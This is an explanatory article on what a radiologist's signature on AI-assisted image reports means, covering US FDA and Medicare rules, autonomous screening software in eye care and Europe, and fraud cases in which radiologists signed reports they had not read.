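# Radiologist sign-off on AI-read images as a model of accountability-based human roles

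## What does a radiologist's signature on a report mean?

A radiologist is a physician who specialises in reading images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), to find and follow disease. Many patients never meet the radiologist who reads their images. The patient's own doctor receives a written report, which becomes final when the radiologist signs it. Treatment, billing and legal claims all rely on the signed report.

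Much of the work behind the report now involves software. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 devices that use artificial intelligence, and according to Knowable Magazine about three-quarters of them were for radiology. Some detect abnormalities, some sort the queue of unread studies, and some write report text. In almost all cases a physician still signs the report. This is a form of sign-off, in which a qualified person approves finished work and thereby takes responsibility for it. Other fields may soon rely on sign-off too, including AI research, where people may have to approve studies carried out by AI systems.

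A radiologist who signs a report may be acting as a check on the software, as the person answerable for the result, or as both. A check looks at the images and catches what the software got wrong. An answerable person is someone a patient, a hospital or a court can hold responsible for the result, whether or not that person had a fair chance of catching the error. The ordinary course of a single report shows how a radiologist can fill one role without the other.

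### One chest X-ray, from order to final report

Suppose a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and the physician suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray. In US hospitals, an authorised practitioner must date and authenticate that order before the examination, under guidance that CMS (2015) wrote for its hospital inspectors. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans.) The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a professional guideline last revised in 2025, calls for the ordering physician to provide the patient's signs and symptoms and suggests adding a specific question for the radiologist to answer.

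A technologist positions the patient, takes the images and sends them to the hospital's archive. The study then appears on the radiologist's worklist, a queue of unread studies. When the radiologist opens it, the reading should follow a routine. Larson, a professor of radiology at Stanford, told the Radiological Society of North America that one of the best defences against bias is to search the image in a systematic pattern and to review the history, the reason for the examination, and earlier examinations with their reports. For this patient, an X-ray from two years ago could show whether a small spot in the right lung is an old scar or something new.

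The radiologist dictates what the images show, and speech-recognition software turns the dictation into text. Most reports end with an "impression", a short conclusion that answers the question in the imaging order. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) recommends a plain statement such as "there is no evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) over a blanket warning that the test cannot exclude disease. It also recommends mentioning real limits, such as how poorly a chest X-ray detects a blood clot in the lung, and proofreading for speech-recognition errors.

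The radiologist then signs the report, usually with a click. A user guide for the software company Optum's imaging system describes a workflow in which signing releases the report to the referring physician. If the result is critical, a support staff member also contacts that physician and records the conversation in an addendum, an addition to a signed report. The radiologist reviews the addendum and signs it separately. Corrections also go into addenda, for example if the radiologist learns the next day of an older CT scan that changes the meaning of the spot in the lung. If the correction could affect the patient's health, the American College of Radiology also wants it communicated in a way that reasonably ensures the treating physician receives it.

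AI can enter this sequence at several points, all before the signature. Triage software examines each study when it arrives and moves it up the worklist if it looks abnormal, so the radiologist reads the same images in a different order. Detection software marks suspicious areas. Measurement software outlines a lesion or calculates a score, such as one for the amount of calcium in the heart's arteries. The researcher Deena Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most of these products answer one question about one type of image, so a department that wanted broad coverage would have to run dozens of them.

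Drafting software changes the radiologist's job more than the other kinds do. A radiologist who works with a mark or a measurement still composes the interpretation, but drafting software writes one before the radiologist has looked at the study. The radiologist's task then shifts from writing to approving, which leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, despite other evidence. All of these tools are assistive AI, meaning that a physician still interprets the study. Regulators have cleared only a few products as autonomous AI, which may issue a result that no physician has read.

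### Four things that one signature does

By signing the chest X-ray report, the radiologist states that a physician interpreted the images, which is false if nobody qualified looked at them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* for hospitals requires the practitioner who performs a radiology service to sign "reports of his or her interpretations", and CMS tells its inspectors to look for the signature of the practitioner who read and evaluated the findings.

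Signing also makes the report official. A preliminary report can guide urgent treatment, but the American College of Radiology treats the final report as the definitive record of the examination. A signature can make a report official even if the signer has not read the images. The Canadian Association of Radiologists tolerates proxy signing, in which one radiologist signs what an absent colleague dictated, and does not ask the proxy to review the images. It does call the practice "less desirable" and wants the report to show that the signer and the author are different people.

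The signed report also supports a bill. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions for payment*, Medicare pays for an interpretation only if there is a written report for the patient's hospital record. The fee is for a physician's service, so billing honestly requires that a physician looked at the images, but the paperwork looks the same whether or not one did.

Finally, the signature identifies the person responsible for the result, which again requires only a name. A patient can learn who is responsible for a missed tumour without proving that the signer studied the image, and a signer who never opened the study is more at fault.

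A radiologist's signature can make a report official and identify who is accountable for it even when no physician has read the images, as an American fraud case showed. Rajashakher Reddy ran a company in Atlanta that read images remotely for hospitals across the Southeast. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011), he signed over 70,000 reports in eight months and viewed images of the studies fewer than 5,900 times. Assistants who were not physicians looked at the films and wrote the text. Employees used his password to sign dozens of reports while he was on aeroplanes without internet access. The hospitals received reports that looked like any others. A federal judge sentenced Reddy to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay $919,000 in restitution.

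Part of the proof against Reddy came from computer records of who had opened which images. He had told employees to destroy those records and fabricate new ones. A signature alone doesn't show whether, or how carefully, a radiologist read the images, so judging whether sign-off works as a check requires other evidence, such as access logs, reading times or a second reading of the same images.

A later case is closer to what happens with software drafts, because the signers did open the reports. At a company called The Radiology Group, contractors in India drafted reports and radiologists in the United States signed them. The signing radiologists were supposed to make an "independent and separate review of the images" and then correct the draft, according to the company's 2024 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Some of them "rubber stamped" the drafts instead. One radiologist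 signed more than 100,000 reports and frequently approved draft CT reports in under 30 seconds, the department found, although a CT scan can contain hundreds of images. The signer remained responsible for the content. Reddy's conduct was plain fraud, whereas a radiologist who glances at the images for half a minute and agrees with the draft has looked at them in some sense, and the signature cannot show how carefully.

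### The resident's draft

Radiologists signed reports drafted by other people long before software could draft them. In teaching hospitals, residents, who are physicians in specialist training, do much of the drafting, and a fully qualified radiologist (an attending in the United States, a consultant in Britain) reviews and signs the reports. At night, the resident's reading may be the only one available for hours. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* illustrates the risk with a patient who has a headache. The resident reads the CT scan as normal, the emergency physician sends the patient home, and up to 36 hours later the final reading reveals bleeding in the brain.

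Good practice requires the attending to do more than countersign a resident's report. UTHealth Houston's compliance page *Teaching Physician Attestations* has the attending declare that they personally reviewed the images and the resident's interpretation, and that they agree with the interpretation or have edited it. Medicare does not pay for a countersignature alone. The attestation distinguishes looking at the images from approving the text, which a simple signature does not.

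Signers who review the draft do find discrepancies. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 emergency CT and MRI scans that residents in Nottingham reported overnight during three weeks of 2022 and consultants reviewed the next morning. The consultants disagreed with 144 of the drafts (14.5%). Most discrepancies were minor, but 56 (5.6% of all scans) could have altered the patient's treatment, and in 45 of those the resident had not mentioned the finding. A check of the affected patients' records two years later found no documented harm. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies*, a separate review of 1,250 CT scans, found nearly the same rates, with discrepancies in 14% of scans and major ones in 6%.

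These numbers are good evidence that sign-off can work as a check, but they have one serious gap. They count only the drafts that consultants changed, so if the resident missed a fracture and the consultant, with the resident's text on the screen, missed it too, the scan was recorded as agreement. The Nottingham study also took the consultant's opinion as correct without a panel to confirm it, and a single trainee graded how serious each discrepancy was.

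The precedent applies only partly to machine drafts. The American College of Radiology bars technologists, nurses and other non-physicians from interpreting images, and it treats even a draft meant only for the radiologist as an interpretation. It exempts physicians in training. So the profession has accepted drafts from people who hold a medical degree, are learning to do the signer's job and can explain what they saw when the attending asks. Software meets none of these conditions, and the College's section on who may interpret images lists only people. A report drafted by a resident also normally carries two names, while one drafted by a machine carries only the radiologist's, and Medicare takes a teaching physician's lone signature to mean that he or she personally performed the interpretation.

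### Misses and false alarms

How much a signer can add depends on how often the draft is wrong and in which direction. Two measures describe this. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. A third measure, prevalence, is the share of people tested who have the disease.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 women who attend breast screening, 60 have cancer, a prevalence of 0.6%. The reader, human or machine, has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

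| | Reader flags | Reader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 51 | 9 (misses) | 60 |
| No cancer | 994 (false alarms) | 8,946 | 9,940 |
| Total | 1,045 | 8,955 | 10,000 |

Only 51 of the 1,045 women whom the reader flags have cancer, about one in 20. The reader isn't especially careless, but there are so many healthy women that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true cases. If 600 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same reader would find 510 of them and raise 940 false alarms, so about one flag in three would be right. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, since at the original cancer rate a reader who cleared every woman without looking would be correct 99.4% of the time and find no cancers.

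If software with these figures wrote the first draft and a radiologist signed it, the flagged cases would give the radiologist plenty to overrule. Errors in the cleared cases would be much harder to catch, because only nine of the 8,955 reassuring drafts, or about one in 1,000, would be wrong. The Nottingham consultants, who were reviewing emergency scans of patients far more likely to be ill, found something that could change treatment in about one draft in 18. A radiologist who signed all 8,955 reassuring drafts unread would be right 99.9% of the time, but would have signed nine reports that missed a cancer.

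## Which rules require a physician to sign, and which AI tools may report alone?

A hospital might reasonably ask whether anyone needs to sign AI drafts that report no sign of cancer in breast screening, since nearly all of them would be right. In the United States, hospital, mammography and licensing rules govern the people who interpret images, while the FDA's device rules govern what a company may sell its software to do. Outside mammography, none of these rules explicitly states a general requirement that a physician read every image, and the requirement comes mostly from their combined effect.

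### Who may interpret an image

The hospital rule on signed interpretations dates from 1986 and covers hospitals that take part in Medicare. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a radiologist, for this purpose, as a doctor of medicine or osteopathy with education and experience in radiology, but it also allows an "other practitioner" who performed the service to sign. Each hospital's medical staff decides which studies need a radiologist. For the rest, CMS accepts another authorised practitioner's signature, so an orthopaedic surgeon might sign for a wrist X-ray. The hospital must keep reports and images for at least five years, so someone can later compare a signed report with its images.

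The rule requires a signature on an interpretation that a person has made. It does not address images that nobody interprets, presumably because its drafters saw no need to. On a plain reading, a hospital that let software issue reports would still have trouble complying, because no practitioner would have interpreted the study or could truthfully sign for it. A parallel rule for nuclear medicine, in which patients receive a radioactive tracer before the scan, requires a practitioner approved by the medical staff to sign and date the interpretation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015).

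Mammography has much stricter rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* requires every mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines an interpreting physician as a licensed physician, which rules out software. The physician also needs either board certification or at least three months of formal training, plus 60 hours of education in mammography and 240 mammograms read under supervision in the preceding six months. For those 240 readings, the supervisor must review the images, confirm the trainee's diagnosis and sign the report.

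The mammography rules also include requirements meant to keep the signing physician competent. A physician must read at least 960 mammograms every two years, complete 15 units of continuing education every three years, and take part in the facility's outcomes audit, which compares readings with patients' later outcomes. A physician who reads too few mammograms must return to reading under supervision. These requirements are the closest American radiology comes to a legal guarantee that the person responsible for a report is able to check it.

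Even if the FDA authorised software to clear mammograms unsupervised, the volume requirement would make it awkward to use. If a rural radiologist read 60 mammograms a month and software cleared 60% of them, the radiologist would read only 24. That is below the required average of 40 a month, so the radiologist would lose the qualification needed to read the remaining, harder cases.

These rules rest on state law, and every state restricts the practice of medicine, including diagnosing disease, to people who hold a licence. It is less clear whether software diagnoses anything in the legal sense when a licensed clinician orders the test and acts on the result. The mammography and hospital rules leave that question to the states.

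### What the FDA clears

A company must satisfy the FDA before selling diagnostic software in the United States. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most radiology software belongs to class II, the middle one, and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The company compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA then decides whether the two are substantially equivalent, meaning that the new product has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

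Each device category in the Code of Federal Regulations describes what the software is for and lists "special controls", the tests and warnings that the FDA requires. A company that wants its product to do more than the description allows needs a different category. Four categories cover most of the software that helps radiologists interpret or prioritise images. The case of the 60-year-old from the last section, who has a cough and a spot in his right lung, shows how they differ.

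A **detection aid** could circle a suspicious spot on an image. It may direct the radiologist's attention to parts of the image, but it may not recommend a diagnosis or sort the radiologist's queue. The category excludes products meant to replace a qualified radiologist's review. In 2020, the FDA moved detection aids for several uses, including finding lung nodules on X-rays, into class II. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reported that the lighter class II rules apply to software that works with radiologists and physicians rather than replacing them.

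A **diagnosis aid** helps a radiologist who has already found a spot judge how suspicious it looks. The software returns information such as a score for the likelihood of cancer. The regulation leaves decisions about diagnosis and patient care to the "clinical user". The category covers only lesions that might be cancer.

**Combined detection and diagnosis.** Software in this category can find and characterise a spot on an X-ray, a fracture or another specific finding. Its analysis may inform the main diagnostic decision but may not replace a complete review by a clinician who also considers the rest of the image and the patient's history. For example, a clinician must still compare the spot with the patient's X-ray from two years ago.

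**Triage and notification.** Triage software alerts clinicians that a study may be urgent. It is not allowed to mark a location on the image or remove a case from the reading queue. Every patient's study still goes through the normal reading process. One cleared product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. According to Innolitics, a firm that publishes summaries of FDA device files, the product puts a flag beside these cases without removing them from the queue or changing their order.

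The ban on removing cases matters most for the argument about sign-off. If triage software could remove the studies it cleared from the queue, no radiologist would have a chance to catch its misses. As long as the studies stay in the queue, a mistaken "not urgent" label delays the reading, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

The evidence requirements are also based on a person reading the images. For the detection, diagnosis and combined categories, a company has to show that readers perform better with the device than without it. For combined products, the test readers must match the intended users in training, certification and years of experience. For triage software, the company has to show that the device makes triage more effective, for example by shortening the time until someone looks at a flagged study. Companies also report how the software performs alone, but the central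 claim in a reading aid's clearance is about how physicians perform with it under test conditions.

The device rules guarantee that a product leaves room for a physician's judgement, but they don't oblige the radiologist to read carefully. The FDA regulates what companies sell and largely leaves medical practice to the states and the profession. A radiologist who accepts every mark within seconds is using the product badly, but the company's clearance remains valid.

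### The retinal screener

The main exception is in eye care. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the back of the eye. In this condition, diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, which can cause blindness if untreated. The trade magazine CLP described IDx-DR as the first authorised device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. No earlier device could serve as its predicate, so the company used the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Later products of the same kind can then use ordinary 510(k) clearance.

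The Code of Federal Regulations lists that category under *Diagnostic Devices* as retinal diagnostic software. The company must establish the software's own sensitivity, specificity, and predictive values (how often a positive or negative result is right) under the conditions in which clinics will use it. It must also measure how much results vary with the camera and its operator. It does not have to show that the software improves a reader's performance, because the category's description includes no clinical user who makes the diagnosis.

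When no physician reads the photograph, its quality becomes a safety problem. An eye specialist who receives a blurred photograph notices and asks for another. With IDx-DR, primary care staff take the photographs and may have no training in reading them. If the software returned "no disease" for a photograph too dark to show the retina, a patient with damaged eyes would go home wrongly reassured.

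The software therefore has to check image quality before it reports on disease. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* says that the analysis program determines the quality of the examination as well as the presence or absence of disease. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reported that the software gives a result only if the images are good enough. A later version has three possible outputs, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists as disease detected, disease not detected and insufficient quality. The third output serves the same purpose as a radiologist declining, out of habit, to interpret a study that cannot answer the question. To support this check, the controls for this device category require companies to provide a training programme in taking good pictures and to test whether the programme works.

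The permission is narrow in other ways. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It uses two photographs of each eye from one model of camera and checks only whether the disease is more than mild. The labelling for products in its category must warn against using them to look for anything else and stress that patients need follow-up care. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, so the software's result is final only when it is negative, and only until the next screening.

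The eye-screening device also took over little work that physicians had been doing. When the FDA authorised it, an agency official said that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. For many of these patients, the alternative to a software result was no examination. Radiologists, by contrast, already read every scan, which may help explain why software was allowed to report without a physician in eye screening first. Accountability for wrong results also works differently here, since the maker offers an indemnity where a report would normally have a physician's signature.

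### Radiologists ask the FDA to wait, and drafting software arrives

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. They doubted that the agency could assure the software's safety without more rigorous testing and better monitoring after products went on sale. The two societies had an interest in the outcome because they represent the people whose work such software would replace, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. A chest X-ray can show many different diseases, while IDx-DR, the retinal tool that set the precedent, checks for only one.

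A physician still signs the reports from the software that has since come closest to writing them. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a tool that drafts breast-ultrasound reports (K260303). Other drafting products received breakthrough designations in 2026, which give companies earlier and more frequent contact with FDA reviewers but no right to sell the products. The FDA also issued a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, which could lead to new rules but does not itself change any.

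Software that drafts reports does not fit well into the older categories. A detection aid may mark a spot in the lung but not recommend a diagnosis, whereas software that drafts a full report would name the spot, characterise it, compare it with earlier images and write the impression.

### Harrison.ai's petition

A recent dispute over these rules concerned how much the FDA could rely on radiologists to notice software errors. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, sells imaging AI in more than 40 countries. In October 2025 the consulting firm Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on its behalf to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review.

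The exemption would have covered all four assistive categories, with conditions. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, a company would have needed at least one earlier clearance in the detection, diagnosis or combined categories before it could sell further products in any of those three without review. It would also have had to monitor its products after sale, publish information about them and train users. The special controls would have stayed in force. PRIA's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025) explains that, by law, the exemption would have taken effect automatically if the FDA had not answered the petition within 180 days, by around April 20, 2026.

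Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. RSNA accepted that the petition identified real problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The ACR's chief executive, Dana Smetherman, warned that a partial exemption could encourage "strategically flexible interpretations" and that companies with little regulatory experience might misjudge which products qualified (quoted in Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). The ACR favoured accrediting the hospitals and practices that use AI, so that each site would check its software before and after installing it.

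The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026, in a 16-page letter that Carey quotes at length. The agency said that an earlier clearance does not show that a company can develop its next product properly, because a test for finding lesions differs from a test for scoring lesions that a physician has already found. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission under one product code for detection and diagnosis software, partly because of problems with performance testing, even though many of the companies already had a clearance. The agency also said the petition gave it no way to evaluate the monitoring plans that companies would write for themselves. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* adds that the agency was concerned about the limits of monitoring after sale.

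One of the petitioner's arguments concerned the value of the radiologist's signature. The petitioner argued that software changes that could affect safety are "readily detected by users, licensed radiologists" when they look at the images, or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed. For an individual patient, it may not be known whether the radiologist's reading and the software's output match the true state of the disease until after a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a physician often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one.

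The FDA has the better argument about gradual loss of accuracy. If an update lowered the sensitivity of the screening software in the earlier example from 85% to 80%, the software would miss 12 cancers among 10,000 women instead of nine. A radiologist reading those mammograms could not notice three extra misses among nearly 9,000 reassuring results, especially if the radiologist missed them too. Catching such a decline requires someone to compare many results with what later happened to the patients. The petition has a stronger case for crude failures, since a radiologist would soon notice software that flagged every image or marked collapsed lungs on normal X-rays.

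In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai read the figure about holds the opposite way, as a sign that the FDA's expectations need examining. It also rejected the agency's suggested alternative, a predetermined change control plan, which gives a company advance permission for specified future updates. Harrison.ai argued that such plans leave the main problem unsolved, because the evidence rules suit narrow products and the company wants to sell software that evaluates more than 100 findings at once. Harrison.ai says in its petition that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and the company gains if regulators accept the petition.

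The reply supports a suggestion from the public comments that the FDA accept tests of the software alone in place of studies that compare many readers with and without it. Reader studies are expensive, and Harrison.ai fairly complains that they often do not reflect ordinary practice. But the proposal is justified on the grounds that clinicians routinely verify the software's recommendations, and tests of the software alone cannot show whether they do. The proposal would therefore remove the evidence for its own assumption. The hold figure is weaker evidence than either side suggests, because a hold means only that the FDA wants more information before it decides. Either careless submissions or excessive demands could lead to a record of holds.

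### Europe lets software clear normal images

European law has gone further. Companies there need a CE mark, and for riskier devices they must first get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Most software that informs diagnosis falls into the middle or upper of the four risk classes, of which class IIb is the second highest.

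In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which can issue reports without a radiologist on chest X-rays that it finds free of abnormalities. X-rays with possible abnormalities go to radiologists as before.

Vara, a Berlin company, announced a similar certificate for mammograms on September 2, 2026. According to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026), its software may report an examination as normal on its own if it classifies the images as clearly normal, and every other examination goes to a radiologist. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says the software is the first breast-screening AI with this permission. The company has worked in Germany's national screening programme since 2019, where radiologists remained responsible for reviewing the mammograms. The evidence it cites for the product includes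 a study there of more than 460,000 women.

A company could not sell Vara's product in the United States as a triage device for this purpose, because the FDA's triage category excludes it. A new FDA category alone would not be enough, since the mammography report would still need the name of an interpreting physician.

Vara and Oxipit both start with images their software classifies as normal, where a radiologist's second look finds the least. Errors in these results are rare, and programmes that have two radiologists read every image pay twice to look for them. Leaving these images to the software saves money, but the few women whose cancers it misses lose the chance that a radiologist would have seen them.

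Vara has tried to replace part of that lost check with monitoring. A system called ATMON tracks each screening site's equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection rate and recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests). If these measures move outside set limits, ATMON can stop automatic clearing at that site and send the examinations back to radiologists. This addresses gradual losses of accuracy that an individual reader would not notice, and in that respect it may work better than a signature. It cannot help a woman whose cancer the software has already missed. Vara is also monitoring its own product, and TechRepublic's account of the system is based on Vara's announcements.

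The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, does not require a person to approve each AI reading of a medical image. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, including medical devices that need outside certification, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. A hospital could meet these conditions by supervising the software as a whole. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, and generally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

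The duty also does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, European medical device law and each country's own rules on who may interpret images are the main constraints.

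A certificate allows a company to sell software for a given use, but a screening programme still has to adopt it. Organised breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram, so a programme would need to change its reading rules before Vara's software could clear anyone alone. TechRepublic names no site that has done so, and Oxipit's certificate does not by itself show that any hospital routinely issues reports on chest X-rays that no radiologist has read. The established example of a certified device reporting alone in ordinary care is still the American retinal screener, which reads photographs that would never have gone to a radiologist.

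## How does payment depend on a physician's reading?

Even if the FDA allowed software to clear chest X-rays on its own, an American radiology practice could lose income by using it that way. Medicare pays a separate fee for a physician's interpretation of an image, and a practice can honestly claim it only if a physician has interpreted the image. Many private insurers set their prices in relation to Medicare's, so the same incentive applies to much of American radiology.

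### Two fees for one scan

Medicare pays for an imaging study in two parts. The technical fee covers the scanner, the technologist and the room, and the professional fee covers the interpretation and the written report. An imaging centre that owns its scanner and employs its radiologists bills for both as a single "global" fee. For a hospital patient, the hospital collects the technical payment and the radiologist's group bills for the reading. The physician fee schedule does not cover a hospital's costs of producing the films (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

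Medicare calculates both fees from relative value units (RVUs), a points system that lets it compare services as different as a chest X-ray and a hip replacement. It assigns each service points for the physician's work, the practice's overhead and the cost of malpractice insurance. It then adjusts the points for local costs and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. For 2026 the factor is $33.4009 for most physicians and $33.5675 for those in certain alternative payment schemes, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025).

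The X-ray rates below come from a published *2026 Final Medicare National Fee Schedule*, and the CT rates come from the billing reference site D3Rx. Neither set of rates is adjusted for location.

| 2026 national rate | Technical fee | Professional fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, one view | $17.38 | $8.47 | $25.85 |
| Chest CT, no contrast | $83.17 | $49.43 | $132.60 |

The CT carries 3.97 RVUs, which comes to $132.60 at $33.4009 per RVU. The reading accounts for about 1.48 of those RVUs, including 1.05 for the physician's work. A radiologist who read 60 of these X-rays and 30 of these CTs in a day would bring in about $1,990 in professional fees, three-quarters of it from the CTs. The group might pass that money on as a salary, a share of profits or a rate per RVU. A rate per RVU rewards speed and affects which studies radiologists choose to read.

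The value of a reading can also fall. In 2026 CMS cut the points for most services that it does not value by time by 2.5%, reasoning that physicians get faster at them. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* quotes the agency's complaint about "distorted payment values" that favour procedures over time-intensive care. AuntMinnie's *Medicare updates 2026* put the reduction in radiologists' hospital fees at 3%, before a rise in the conversion factor offset most of it. According to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, CMS proposed in July 2026 to lower the factor to $32.84 for most physicians in 2027 because a one-time 2.5% increase expires. If the points stayed the same, the fee for reading the CT would drop by about 80 cents.

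### What the biller must have done

To earn the professional fee, a physician must satisfy section 415.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Besides the written report, it requires the reading to be an "identifiable, direct, and discrete" service to one patient. It also incorporates the general conditions for physician services in hospitals from section 415.102, which require that a physician personally furnish the service, that it contribute directly to the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that it be of a kind that ordinarily requires a physician.

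Under Section 415.180, which covers teaching hospitals, Medicare pays for a reading only if a physician other than a resident performed or reviewed it. The section once also specified what the paperwork had to show, but that paragraph is blank in the current Code of Federal Regulations. The requirement that attending physicians look at the images themselves, which they attest to having done, comes from Medicare's instructions to its contractors.

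Neither section sets a minimum reading time or a standard of accuracy. Payment depends on whether the physician looked at the images, so a physician who looks at every image but misses a tumour still earns the fee, while signing an accurate report without looking does not qualify.

Medicare normally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency X-ray and means to pay for the one that guided treatment, according to *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020), guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims. Suppose the man with the cough is 66 and on Medicare. The emergency physician glances at his X-ray at two in the morning, notes "pneumonia" and starts antibiotics. A radiologist signs a full report at eight. The emergency physician's note guided treatment, but it counts as a "review", which earns no separate fee, because it lacks a complete written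 report like a specialist's. A fuller report at two in the morning might have earned the emergency physician the $8 and left the radiologist unpaid.

An older contractor policy went further. The version quoted on a forum for medical coders (AAPC's *Medicare Part B Policy Palmetto GBA MAC*) required documentation to show that the report was "more than a repetition of a computerized interpretation" and that the interpreter had done cognitive work. That test would be awkward to apply to reports drafted by software, because a careful radiologist has no reason to change a correct draft.

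### The case against Rajashakher Reddy

Reddy, the Atlanta radiologist, received a prison sentence in 2011, but an appeals court threw out all his convictions two years later. The account of unread reports is therefore the prosecution's case, not a settled finding.

A grand jury first indicted Reddy in November 2009. The Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Indicted for Fraudulent Medical Practices* (2009) announced charges of wire fraud, mail fraud, health care fraud and obstruction of justice. Prosecutors later expanded the indictment to 37 counts. Reddy's company ordinarily charged the hospitals, which then billed Medicare and other insurers, so a signer can face health care fraud charges over claims that someone else submitted. In July 2011 a jury convicted him on 32 counts and acquitted him on five counts of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist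 Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011).

The government relied heavily on the gap between the number of reports in Reddy's name and the far smaller number of recorded image views. Its expert testified that nobody could physically have read so many studies. The defence attacked the logs, which recorded views through the company's main server in Atlanta but not through servers at client hospitals, where Reddy said he often worked. Another of the company's radiologists, who had worked at one of those hospitals, had 64 recorded views for about 7,077 reports. The company's own IT director, a prosecution witness, called the logs "junk". An assistant who drafted reports testified that Reddy had criticised his mistakes all day on a date when the logs recorded Reddy viewing 26 images and issuing 253 reports.

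Reddy also wanted the jury to hear from Benjamin Sacks, a radiologist who had re-read 1,060 of the company's studies and agreed with Reddy's report in 1,053. The trial judge excluded the review as unreliable, partly because Sacks had picked cases himself from randomly generated lists. On August 16, 2013, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, ruled that the judge was wrong to exclude it. Voorhees (2013), in *United States v. Reddy*, wrote for the court that the government's circumstantial evidence was strong, but that excluding the review had cut short a cogent defence because the jury could have inferred from such accurate reports that a radiologist had made them. The court vacated every conviction, including the one for falsifying records, and sent the case back for a new trial.

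The court's inference depends on the assumption that the assistants who wrote the drafts could not have been right so often on their own. If software can produce drafts that accurate, a high rate of agreement no longer suggests that a physician looked at the images. Access logs would then matter more, but Reddy's case shows that they can be misleading when they cover only some of the places where people read. The government offered no evidence that any patient was harmed, and did not need to, because the alleged fraud was selling a physician's reading that had not taken place.

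The case of The Radiology Group, whose radiologists signed drafts by contractors in India, is a firmer precedent because the company and its chief executive, Anand Lalaji, admitted the conduct. They agreed in March 2024 to pay $3.1 million (Justice Department, *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*). They acknowledged knowing that they could bill federal programmes only if a US-based, licensed radiologist had reviewed all the images as well as the draft. They also admitted that their claims listed physicians who had not done the readings.

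A practice that replaced the contractors with software and approved its drafts without reviewing the images would probably violate the same standard. Reed Smith, a law firm that advises healthcare companies, concluded more generally that an official interpretation "must be real" and that billing for one that a radiologist merely signed off on could invite scrutiny.

### How Medicare pays for software

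In its first long experiment with paying for radiology software, Medicare kept the physician's fee intact and paid extra for the software. From 2001 it added about $7 when a radiologist read a mammogram with computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots, so a centre that screened 10,000 women a year could collect about $70,000. Medicare paid this without asking whether it helped find more cancers. By 2008 radiologists used the software on roughly three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms, although large studies found little or no gain in accuracy. In 2018 Medicare folded the extra payment into the ordinary mammography fee.

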